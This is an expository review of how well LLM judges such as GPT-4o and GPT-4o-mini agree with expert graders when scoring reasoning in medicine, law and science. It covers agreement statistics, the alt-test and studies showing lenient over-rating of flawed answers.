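All of these statistics are correct, but Spearman's correlation and the ICC for consistency measure ordering, while the others also depend on how high the scores are. Ordering may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which of two models reasons better, provided that the judge inflates both models' scores equally. How high the scores are does matter for a claim that a model's rationales are mostly free of false statements, and scores from a judge like this one would be badly misleading there.

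An error in level can be easier to fix. Subtracting 2 from each of the judge's scores would make four of the five match the expert's. Researchers can estimate such a correction from a calibration sample, a set of items that both experts and the judge have graded. Subtraction can't recover the difference between the two rationales that the expert scored 3 and 4, because the judge gave both a 5.

Comparing only the means can be as misleading as comparing only the order. If the judge had scored the five rationales 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, its mean would equal the expert's, but its rank correlation with the expert's scores would be −0.92.

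Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found a real case in which ordering and level come apart. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and compared the scores with the median of three experts' ratings. They used ordinal alpha and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of summaries two graders put in the same order. They also calculated alpha between each expert and the median of the other two, and the last column gives the average:

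| Criterion | Gemma 3, tau | Gemma 3, alpha | Qwen 3.5, tau | Qwen 3.5, alpha | Experts, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

For fluency, both judges' rank correlations are lower than for the other criteria but still positive, while alpha falls below zero. The judges ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did but scored them far too low. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time. The low scores may be partly because the summaries were all in lower case and the judges' rubric listed capitalisation errors as something to look for. The experts seem to have been more forgiving of these errors. A judge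 that gave every summary 5 for fluency would have matched the experts 86% of the time without distinguishing between the summaries.

On relevance, both judges have a higher alpha than the experts do. This doesn't quite show that the judges are better than an expert. Their scores were compared with the median of three experts, while each expert's scores were compared with the median of only two, which is a noisier target. The experts had also already revised their ratings in a second round, after which a related measure of agreement between them rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Revision can remove careless mistakes, but the revised ratings are no longer first, independent judgments.

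### Statistics that don't need experts

Test–retest reliability is how often a judge repeats its own scores when run again. It can be measured without paying experts, but Norman and colleagues found that it can be very high in a judge with an obvious fault. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini had a test–retest reliability of 0.896 but changed 38% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

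Another approach borrows from classical test theory, which psychologists developed to study exams. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines a statistic called KR-20, which measures whether answers that satisfy one point on a yes-or-no checklist also tend to satisfy the others. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each containing a random selection of the ten points on a checklist, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained.

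On the 180 answers for which the judge returned readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522. Someone might take this as a sign of a mediocre judge. But when Zhu calculated KR-20 from the correct verdicts, it was 0.523. The figure came mainly from the way the answers were built. The ten points had an average correlation of only 0.098 with one another, and a standard version of the formula turns that into

10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52

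whoever did the grading. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

The ICC has a milder form of the same problem, even though it does compare graders. Its formula includes the variance between rationales, so if all the rationales in a sample are about equally good, the ICC will be low even for an accurate judge. Researchers should report the spread of the experts' scores along with the ICC.

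Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects, with confidence intervals. As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer (interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, which can show where to look for the cause. To calculate these rates, a researcher needs the correct verdicts, which for real rationales usually means asking experts.

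### The alt-test

None of these statistics settles how much agreement is enough. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, uses the experts themselves as the standard. It tests whether the judge is closer to the other experts than a left-out expert is. Fan and colleagues applied it to law exam answers that three legal experts had scored independently from 0 to 10:

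1. Leave out one expert and, for each answer, take the mean of the other two experts' scores.
2. See whether the judge or the left-out expert is closer to that mean. The closer one wins the answer.
3. Test whether the judge won more often than chance would explain.
4. Repeat this for each expert, with a correction for having run several tests.

If three experts rate an answer 4, 7 and 8 and the judge rates it 6, the mean without the first expert is 7.5. The judge is 1.5 points from that mean and the first expert is 3.5 points from it, so the judge wins that comparison. The judge passes the test if it significantly beats at least half of the experts.

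The judge in the main test combined GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, using the lowest of their three scores as the final score. On 50 answers, it beat the three experts 36 to 14, 34 to 16 and 37 to 13, and all three results were statistically significant. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o alone also outperformed the experts.

A judge can pass this test more easily when the experts disagree. Without using any legal knowledge, a judge could give every answer the experts' overall average score. It would come closer to the other experts than the left-out one about half the time if the experts' scores had an ICC for absolute agreement of 0.5, and more often if the ICC were lower. The three legal experts had an average quadratic weighted kappa, a similar measure, of 0.49. The combined judge won between 68% and 74% of the time, clearly more often than such a judge would have, but the test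 was not very hard to pass. The experts agreed better on ordering, with an average correlation of 0.70, than on the scores themselves, which differed by 1.95 points on average.

A judge can also pass the alt-test while over-rating. If its scores are always one point too high but otherwise accurate, they may still be closer to the other experts' scores than those of an expert who is sometimes three points too high and sometimes three too low. Fan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that GPT-4o was the most generous. Taking the lowest of three scores counteracts generosity, but a researcher who uses GPT-4o alone lacks that protection and needs to compare its mean score with the experts' even if it has passed the test.

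## The case that GPT-4o can stand in for expert graders

Researchers who defend GPT-4o as a judge claim that using it in place of an expert grader would change a study's results no more than hiring a different expert would, and would cost far less. This can be true even if some of GPT-4o's scores are wrong, because experts also disagree with one another, so the results of a study with one expert grader depend partly on who that expert is. The defenders usually add that GPT-4o needs a clear rubric and something written by experts to compare the response with.

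Researchers can test this claim statistically. The alt-test, which a combined judge including GPT-4o passed on law exam answers, leaves out one expert at a time. A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (2026), draws a panel of several human ratings for each item, then makes a second panel by replacing one of those ratings with the judge's. It repeats this many times with resampled items. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not statistically worse than agreement within the all-human panels. The raters don't all have to rate the same items, and about 100 items are often enough.

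Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, concluded that language models can "sometimes replace humans". GPT-4o and other closed models did better than the open ones they examined, and judge quality varied with the prompting technique.

### Checking rationales against experts' steps

Some of the best evidence for this position comes from MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions that Zhou and colleagues built. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. Twelve models then answered the questions. GPT-4o-mini received the question, a model's whole rationale and one step of the physicians' reasoning at a time, and decided whether the rationale supported that step. A rationale's score is the share of the physicians' steps it supports.

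Ten medical professionals graded the models' rationales as well. Zhou and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini without the expert steps, giving it only the question, the correct answer and the rationale, so it had to estimate how many steps the answer needed.

| | Medical experts | GPT-4o-mini with expert steps | GPT-4o-mini without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average score for a model | 0.453 | 0.482 | 0.823 |
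| Highest average score for a model | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.907 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | – | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking of models | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

A tau of 0.88 means the judge and the experts ordered only about four of the 66 pairs among the twelve models differently. Without the expert steps, they differed on about 31, which is close to what a random ranking would give. The judge also gave every model a high score when it had no steps to check against, so the case for GPT-4o-mini depends entirely on the physicians' work. Small changes to the prompt mattered much less. Across five rewordings, the average score for one model's rationales ranged only from 0.538 to 0.567.

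Zhou and colleagues also compared individual verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini credited a rationale with a step, the experts agreed 84.9% of the time, averaged over the twelve models (the judge's precision). It credited 83.9% of the steps the experts credited (its recall).

These averages don't show how often the judge passed a step that the experts had rejected, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. MedGemma-27B, the model with the highest expert score, got 0.759 from the experts, and the judge's precision and recall on its rationales were 0.900 and 0.922. Out of 1,000 expert steps, the experts would credit 759 and reject 241. The judge would credit 700 of the steps the experts credited and 78 of those they rejected, or about a third of the rejected steps. For Med42-70B, which had the lowest expert score, the same calculation gives about a sixth. Both fractions are approximate because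 the published scores are averaged over questions, not steps.

GPT-4o wrongly credited 78 steps and wrongly rejected 59. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its average score for MedGemma-27B was only 0.01 above the experts'. Such errors do little harm when a researcher is comparing models, but they matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular rationale is sound.

In one of the wrongly credited steps, GPT-4o-mini counted as correct an idea that Qwen3-32B had tried and later rejected in its rationale. The judge also made the opposite error, lowering a score for supposedly missing key information when the experts found everything essential there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable judge might make fewer such mistakes.

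Their method measures how fully a rationale covers known steps. The steps contain mechanisms and facts, but each rationale gets a single score, so mechanism, logic and factual correctness aren't scored separately. A false statement lowers the score only if it interferes with one of the expert steps. Suppose a model corrected glycogen to glutathione in the paracetamol rationale but added the false and potentially deadly claim that children under ten are immune to this kind of poisoning. If the expert steps were the same four corrected ones, the rationale could still score 1.0.

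It is also unclear how independent the experts' grades were. Zhou and colleagues describe the grading in two ways. In one, the experts decided for themselves how many steps a question needed and counted how many the rationale contained. In the other, they looked for the steps that the physicians had already written. The second procedure would make it easier for the experts and the judge to agree, since both would be working from the same list. Zhou and colleagues also do not report how often two experts agreed on the same rationale, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4o-mini did as well as another expert would have.

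### Expert material in law

*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether expert material helps, this time in legal reasoning. Two licensed lawyers scored five models' answers to 87 questions from the Greek bar exams, giving separate scores from 1 to 10 for the facts of the case, the cited articles of law and the analysis. All the candidate judges saw the correct answer. In one version of the prompt, they also saw which passages of that answer legal experts had marked as relevant to each score, and which words in those passages were crucial.

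Chlapanis and colleagues measured agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly the lawyers' scores and the judge's scores separate each pair of models. If the lawyers' scores give a p-value of 0.02 for one model being better than another, and the judge's scores give 0.12, the difference is 0.10 and the pair counts as 0.90. Agreement is the average over all pairs.

| Judge | Correct answer only | With marked passages |
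|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

With the marked passages, GPT-4.1-mini matched a larger model, but two of the other judges got worse. Adding expert material therefore does not always help, and a research group would have to test it with its own judge. GPT-4o was not among the judges in this comparison. The figures also pool the three scores, and with five models they reflect the ordering of only ten pairs.

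Fan and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of law exam answers. Their prompt tells the judge to compare each answer with a professor's model answer and to penalise mistakes such as invented or incorrect citations of statutes. GPT-4o and the three other judges they examined in more detail differed most from the legal experts on answers the experts disagreed about. This is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-4o has difficulty with the same borderline answers, because the experts' average is less reliable when they disagree, and even a perfect judge would then tend to be further from it. Each answer also gets only one score, so the scores can't separate factual errors, such as an invented statute, from bad inferences.

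### Adding GPT-4o to a panel of clinicians

The most direct comparison between GPT-4o and an additional expert comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which validated a chatbot safety benchmark called VERA-MH. The researchers generated 90 conversations between chatbots and language models playing users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Six licensed mental health clinicians took part, and three independently rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts when necessary and whether it guided the user to human help. GPT-4o rated the same conversations using the items and instructions from the clinicians' 30-item form.

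On this task, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians almost as often as they agreed with each other. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17.0%), while GPT-4o and a clinician disagreed in 232 of 1,350 (17.2%). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 with GPT-4o added as another rater.

Bentley and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus, which was normally the rating that at least two of the three chose. A majority vote is easier to agree with than one person's rating, so this doesn't mean GPT-4o is better than a clinician.

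Overall agreement this good can hide a large difference on one aspect. Clinicians rated chatbots as having "high potential for harm" on respecting the limits of AI in 37 of 270 ratings (13.7%), 27 of them because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition. GPT-4o gave that rating in only 3 of 90 cases (3.3%), and only once because of a diagnosis. But on guiding users to human care, it was harsher than the consensus more often than it was more lenient. Across all five aspects, it was harsher in 25 of 380 comparisons and more lenient in another 25, so neither tendency is visible in the total.

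GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus also varied by chatbot, with an alpha of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations, and there were only 30 conversations per chatbot, so the difference need not reflect a bias by GPT-4o towards its own output.

The clinicians were experienced, but they all worked for one company, had trained on the rubric together and received feedback between rounds. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less with one another and with GPT-4o. More importantly for grading rationales, VERA-MH tests how a chatbot treats a person at risk. It does not test mechanism or logic, and factual accuracy is only a minor part of it, such as whether a crisis line is valid. The main results also combine the five aspects, and a supplement reports the alpha for each.

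### When the scale changes the result

Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *RECITE*, made a similar comparison and got very different results on two scales. In their benchmark, models revise a clinical trial's eligibility criteria, which determine who may take part, according to a document that explains what should change. GPT-4o then compares the revision with the criteria the trial actually adopted. It scores the match from 0 to 4 and gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the revision is correct.

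Ten experts rated 160 revisions to check GPT-4o's ratings. On the 0-to-4 scale, GPT-4o's quadratic weighted kappa with the experts was 0.694, which is within the range of agreement between the experts (0.531 to 0.823). But its kappa for the yes-or-no verdicts was only 0.292, with a standard deviation almost as large.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl attribute the drop to the yes-or-no scale, which discards information about partial agreement. Quadratic weights, by contrast, give partial credit when ratings differ only slightly.

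GPT-4o's cut-off for a "yes" may also have been too strict. When it graded revisions written by GPT-4o, it gave 75.3% of them a 3 or a 4, where a 3 means a good match with minor differences. Yet it accepted only 20% of them as correct, fewer than the 25% that got a 4. If the experts accepted minor differences, they and GPT-4o would often disagree about whether a revision was correct even when they agreed about how close it was to the target. A clearer definition of "correct" might then remove much of the disagreement.

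The human range is itself uncertain. The ten experts produced 200 ratings that could be paired with GPT-4o's, spread over 160 revisions. At least 120 of those revisions had only one expert rating, so the figures for agreement between experts must come from 40 revisions at most. Ro and Abbasi-Asl acknowledge that nobody has measured the judge's reliability at scale.

RECITE is also an easier test of factual knowledge than grading a rationale would be. GPT-4o can detect a wrong threshold for kidney function in a revision by comparing it with the threshold in the target text, without knowing which threshold is medically sensible. The benchmark has no separate scores for mechanism or logic, because it compares lists of rules rather than explanations.

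### Scoring logic and factuality separately

Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade reasoning, with separate scores for logic and factuality. Of their four criteria, faithfulness and coherence correspond roughly to logic. Utility covers whether each step helps solve the problem and whether the calculations are right. Scoring 13,500 rationales cost about $12.

To check the judge, ten people each scored 50 different rationales on the same four criteria without seeing its scores. This produced 2,000 pairs of human and judge scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In 78% of the pairs, the two scores were within one point of each other.

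The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores on a 5-point scale are often within one point of each other by chance. Two graders who picked scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 is better evidence, but the rationales came from nine models of very different quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most confident rationales averaged 88.5 for the best model and 26.3 for the worst, and a non-expert could correctly rank rationales that far apart. The judge and the annotators had also both seen the correct answer. If both marked down rationales that ended in a wrong answer, their scores would be correlated even if neither had examined the steps carefully.

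The correlation also pools all four criteria. Scores on the three criteria other than factuality rise and fall almost together, so the pooled correlation could be fairly high even if GPT-4o-mini and the annotators hardly agreed about factuality. Pathak and colleagues don't report agreement for each criterion.

They also don't describe the annotators as experts. That may not matter for arithmetic word problems, where a careful reader can check each step. But the rationales also covered graduate-level science, where someone without training could easily miss a false claim. Because no two annotators scored the same rationale, the study can't show whether GPT-4o-mini agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

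### Giving GPT-4o part of the job

The case for GPT-4o is strongest for ranking models and checking for steps that experts have already written down. MedThink-Bench supports both uses, though its judge was GPT-4o-mini. VERA-MH reports that GPT-4o can apply a detailed form about as consistently as trained clinicians. But none of the four main studies reports how well the judge agreed with experts on factual correctness alone, so they can't rule out that it misses false statements experts would catch.

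The time savings are also smaller than a comparison of grading times suggests, because Zhou and colleagues timed only the grading and left out the hours that physicians spent writing the steps. The physicians have to write the steps only once, though, and anyone can then use them to grade a new model with little extra effort, so the savings grow with the number of models compared.

Some researchers have used GPT-4o for only part of the grading. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), two experts and six language models evaluated 920 explanations, and GPT-4o's judgements were closest to the experts'. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check whether another 4,140 explanations had the right structure and attributes. They did not let it decide whether an explanation was good, partly because a model may favour its own writing.

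## The case that GPT-4o rewards plausible text and over-rates facts

Critics of GPT-4o as a judge claim that it over-rates the factual correctness of explanations that sound right. A narrower claim is that it over-rates factual correctness but agrees well with experts on mechanism and logic. If that is true, researchers could trust it with those two criteria and pay experts to check only the facts.

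*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about LLM judges in specialist fields. Dietetics experts agreed with the judge 68% of the time about which answer was better, and mental health experts agreed 64% of the time. These were overall preferences, so the disagreements may not have been about facts. Later studies have looked at scores for particular criteria.

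### A law exam that all three models failed

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to read the facts of a dispute and draft a judgment. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, took the exam after the human candidates. The models had the same time limit but could also search statutes, commentary and past rulings.

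The official exam committee marked the three judgments by its usual standards. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria and point limits that the researchers had taken from the committee's documents:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
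| Factual analysis (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| "Logic flow" (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Style and language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

Candidates need 50 points to pass and must avoid fundamental errors. All three models scored below 50, and the committee would have disqualified them for their errors anyway. GPT-4o would have passed all three comfortably.

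GPT-4o's totals were on average 62.7 points higher than the committee's. Legal provisions accounted for 28 of those points and factual analysis for 20.7. Style and language accounted for 2.3, partly because they are worth only 10 points. GPT-4o's language scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude differed from the committee's by one point.

GPT-4o's scores weren't much use for comparing the models either. GPT-4o put Bielik only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, compared with the committee's 29. It also rated Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's, while the committee did the reverse. Subtracting 62.7 from each of GPT-4o's totals would correct the average but leave Bielik with 22 points, nearly three times the committee's score.

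GPT-4o did badly even though it had been given the right answer. Karp and colleagues describe its instructions in two ways, only one of which mentions a correct legal analysis, but the prompt they print contains the exam answers in 12 points. According to those answers, the public body running the tender should have asked a bidder to complete its documents under Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law. The bidder's appeal should therefore succeed, and the public body should pay costs of 18,760 złoty. GPT-4o was also told to check whether the judgment contains the required reasoning, conclusion and legal provisions. This was reference-based judging, yet GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 where the committee gave zero.

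The evidence comes from only three texts, all about the same dispute, with one set of GPT-4o scores for each. GPT-4o did not mark the human candidates' work, so the study can't show whether it would give a good judgment a clearly higher score. With its existing scores already around 90, there was little room for a higher one.

The committee also knew that the judgments came from AI, because legal restrictions prevented a blind comparison. Its members said this made no difference because the texts were so much worse than those of human candidates, but they may have been biased without realizing it. Another committee might also have given some credit for legal provisions, but even if it had given each model 10 points for them, GPT-4o's totals would still have been more than 50 points too high on average.

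GPT-4o does not over-rate all legal answers this badly. When Chae, Yeom and colleagues gave it official replies to questions about Korean fire-safety law, it passed only about 3% of the answers that human raters considered wrong. But there GPT-4o only had to decide whether each answer matched the official reply. For the Polish exam, it had to compare a long document with 12 points and decide how much to deduct for each failing.

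### Errors GPT-4o missed and errors it excused

Karp and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the specific problems behind each score. It made about 20 remarks on the three judgments, mostly about unclear headings, long sentences and a lack of detail. Only one remark identified a specific legal error.

All three judgments named a panel of three adjudicators, although the case called for one. The exam answers in the prompt cite the rule that allows a single adjudicator, but GPT-4o's remarks never mention the mistake. The committee also found that Claude's judgment was wrong about the type of signature, the deadlines and the division of costs. The exam answers cover all three topics, but GPT-4o's remarks on that judgment mention none of them.

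The committee also found that Claude had cited articles of law that do not exist. GPT-4o wrote: "Some legal provisions are not fully elaborated, though correctly referenced." This error was harder to catch because the prompt did not list every article in force, so GPT-4o would have needed prior knowledge of the statute.

GPT-4o did notice a serious problem in Bielik's judgment, which had relied on Article 107(3) when it should have considered Article 107(2), the provision on which the correct answer depends. But GPT-4o called this "a minor discrepancy" and gave the judgment 28 points out of 30. Missing an error and treating it as minor inflate the score equally, but they may need different remedies. More reference material might help a judge that misses errors, while one that treats them as minor may need instructions on how many points to deduct. The prompt gave only the minimum and maximum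 for each criterion.

Some rubrics allow answers with factual errors to pass. In *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare models' answers to 1,757 graduate-level materials science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o labelled each answer "correct", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". A "mostly correct" answer can contain slight inaccuracies but still counts as a pass. Qwen 2.5 7B passed on 901 questions (51.3%), but only 41 of those answers were labelled "correct". The other 860 may have left out details or contained false statements, and the label does not distinguish between the two. The pass rate therefore doesn't show how many answers were free of factual errors.

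GPT-4o's labels matched human experts' labels 77.38% of the time, with particularly high agreement on answers rated "correct". The percentage alone does not show whether GPT-4o was too lenient or too strict when they disagreed. It is also uncertain. The smallest sample that gives exactly 77.38% is 84 verdicts, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 85%.

The reference answers could account for some of the disagreements, because a judge that follows a wrong reference answer will disagree with an expert who recognizes the error. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 drafted the answers from published papers, and GPT-4o merged the drafts. Two doctoral students checked a sample and found that 92.86% were factually correct, relevant and coherent.

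### How often GPT-4o-mini passes bad answers

Cheung and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini as a cheaper judge. It passed far more of the same models' answers than GPT-4o did:

| Model answering | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 46.4% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 3 | 60.5% | 96.1% |

In one case, a model described the compound Li₄SnS₄ as a material for an anode, one of a battery's two electrodes. The compound is a solid electrolyte, which carries ions between the electrodes. GPT-4o caught the error, but GPT-4o-mini did not. GPT-4o-mini also accepted a general account of hydrogen bonding as the answer to a question about how a specific bond affects the shape and stability of a specific molecule.

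The researchers did not compare GPT-4o-mini directly with human experts. But its pass rates could be right only if GPT-4o had wrongly failed more than a third of all the answers from each of these models. That is unlikely given how often GPT-4o agreed with the experts, so GPT-4o-mini was probably over-rating the answers substantially.

In *CLExEval*, M., Roy and colleagues (2026) measured false acceptance more directly. They prepared five versions of each of 40 rare medical cases, from the full case to one with most of the important clues removed. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, generated a diagnosis and an explanation of the reasoning for every version. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the responses on seven criteria, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

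The researchers collected 142 failures, meaning cases the experts had scored 0.25 or less. They gave GPT-4o-mini each case and the correct diagnosis, and asked it to score the failures using the same rubric. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval, so every approval was at least half the scale above the experts' score.

GPT-4o-mini approved 68 of the 142 failures, or 47.9%. M. and colleagues describe this as the share of clinically incorrect outputs that it approved, but the set also includes failures on other criteria, such as clear communication. The results for two of the criteria are more informative:

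- On diagnostic precision, which concerns whether the final diagnosis is right, GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the failures.
- On differential reasoning, which concerns how well the response weighs alternative diagnoses, it approved 97.0%.

The prompt included the correct diagnosis, which probably explains much of this difference. A judge can compare one diagnosis with another fairly easily, but it can't work out from the right diagnosis alone which alternatives a good physician would have considered. Zhou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o-mini also imply two false acceptance rates, and the lower one, about a sixth, is close to the 15.5% here.

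The 97.0% comes from a small number of responses. If each failure belongs to only one criterion, the published percentages fit only 32 approvals out of 33, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to nearly 100%. Some approvals are also to be expected because the researchers picked responses with very low scores, and a new expert would probably have scored some of them higher. But the experts agreed well with one another overall (intraclass correlation 0.80), so a new expert would be very unlikely to approve almost all of them.

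A judge with a high false acceptance rate can still give average scores close to the experts' averages. GPT-4o-mini gave its own responses a mean score of 0.907, and the experts gave GPT-4o-mini's responses a mean of 0.867. If both averages cover the same responses, GPT-4o-mini over-rated itself by only 0.04. Most of those responses were good, so there were few failures to over-rate. A researcher who checked only the averages might conclude that GPT-4o-mini was a reliable judge, even though it approved nearly half of the failures.

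### Whether plausible wording explains the high scores

A high score for a bad explanation doesn't prove that good writing raised the score, because the judge may give high scores to nearly everything.

The Polish exam provides evidence for both explanations. The committee said that GPT-4.1's judgment looked like a genuine ruling until one read it carefully, and it fooled the members at first. GPT-4o may have been misled in the same way. But the committee found Bielik's judgment so terse that it was incomprehensible, said it lacked legal terminology, and gave it 3 points out of 10 for style and language. GPT-4o gave it 8, said some sections were too wordy, and awarded 85 points overall. If polished writing were the main reason for GPT-4o's high scores, GPT-4o should have scored Bielik far lower than GPT-4.1, but the gap was only 3 points. GPT-4o was either lenient regardless of writing quality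 or unable to recognise bad legal writing in Polish.

Good writing could mislead a judge in many of the medical responses. When the models had the fewest clues, the mean score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.453, but the experts still gave GPT-4o-mini 0.881 for communication. In one case, the patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT-o1 mentioned signs of it in its reasoning but then diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage in the small intestine. The experts scored the diagnosis 0, but LLM judges scored it 1 even though they had been given the correct diagnosis.

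M. and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's approval of weak differential reasoning to fluent writing. However, most of that weak reasoning probably came from HuatuoGPT-o1, which the experts scored much lower than GPT-4o-mini on differential reasoning (0.552 against 0.876) and lower on clarity of communication (0.777 against 0.938). Fluency is therefore a less convincing explanation, because GPT-4o-mini was probably approving reasoning from the less fluent of the two models.

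Length may also lead GPT-4o to over-rate factual correctness. Cheung and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini often passed long answers that were wrong, especially those of the distilled DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model also had the highest pass rate of the three models when GPT-4o was the judge, so its answers may have been better as well as longer.

GPT-4o might also prefer text that resembles its own. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had physicians do a blind comparison of GPT-4o's answers to medical questions with those of two medical models. On summaries of clinical notes, the physicians preferred the smaller medical model for factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o to rank anonymised answers from all three models on factual accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness combined.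 They report a significant discrepancy between its ratings and the physicians', and suggest that GPT-4o may have recognised and favoured its own answers.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4o over-rates factual correctness. The ranking does not show whether GPT-4o's scores are too high, and because it combines three criteria, it does not show which of them caused the disagreement. Kocaman and colleagues also write that GPT-4o preferred the smaller medical model, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o favouring itself.

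The physicians did not provide a reliable standard for factuality either. When three of them compared the smaller medical model with GPT-4o on 50 items, the intraclass correlation for a single physician was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version used. At that level, one physician's preference barely predicts another's. The researchers also work for the company that makes the two medical models, and the physicians were its contractors.

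A direct test of the plausibility explanation would keep the claims in a rationale the same and change only the writing. Researchers could write the paracetamol rationale, including its false claim about glycogen, once in confident textbook prose and once in clumsy notes. If GPT-4o gave the textbook version a higher score for factual correctness, the wording would be the cause. None of these studies ran such a test, so the evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can be far too lenient is much stronger than the evidence that plausible writing makes them so.

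### Whether scores for logic are more reliable

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that LLM judges assess logic better than facts. In its benchmark, models write the judgment of a Chinese appeal court, given the first court's judgment and any new evidence. An LLM judge scores each result from 0 to 5 on four criteria. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and the rank correlation between their scores and the LLM judge's was 0.710 for logical reasoning but 0.453 for fact consistency.

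The judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, so the result is not evidence about GPT-4o. "Fact consistency" is also narrower than factual correctness. It measures whether the judgment describes the case accurately and includes the new evidence. A separate criterion, legal application, covers whether the judgment cites the right law. The correlation for that criterion was 0.630, not far below the figure for logic.

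With 50 cases, the correlations are also very uncertain. If the experts reviewed one judgment per case, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations overlap, at roughly 0.54 to 0.83 for logical reasoning and 0.20 to 0.65 for fact consistency. The correlation for fact consistency may also be lower because there was less variation to detect. Across the models and set-ups in the main comparison, average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.54 for fact consistency, but from 1.24 to 2.62 for logical reasoning. Correlations can't show whether DeepSeek-V3.2 over-rated either criterion.

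Comparing these results with those for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini requires looking at how the criteria are defined, not just their names. In the Polish study, "factual analysis" is closer to logic than to factual correctness. GPT-4o's prompt defines it as the consistency of the findings, the soundness of the evaluation of evidence, and whether the decision follows from them. The criterion closest to factual correctness is "legal provisions", which covers whether the judgment selects and interprets the law correctly, but also how the law applies to the case.

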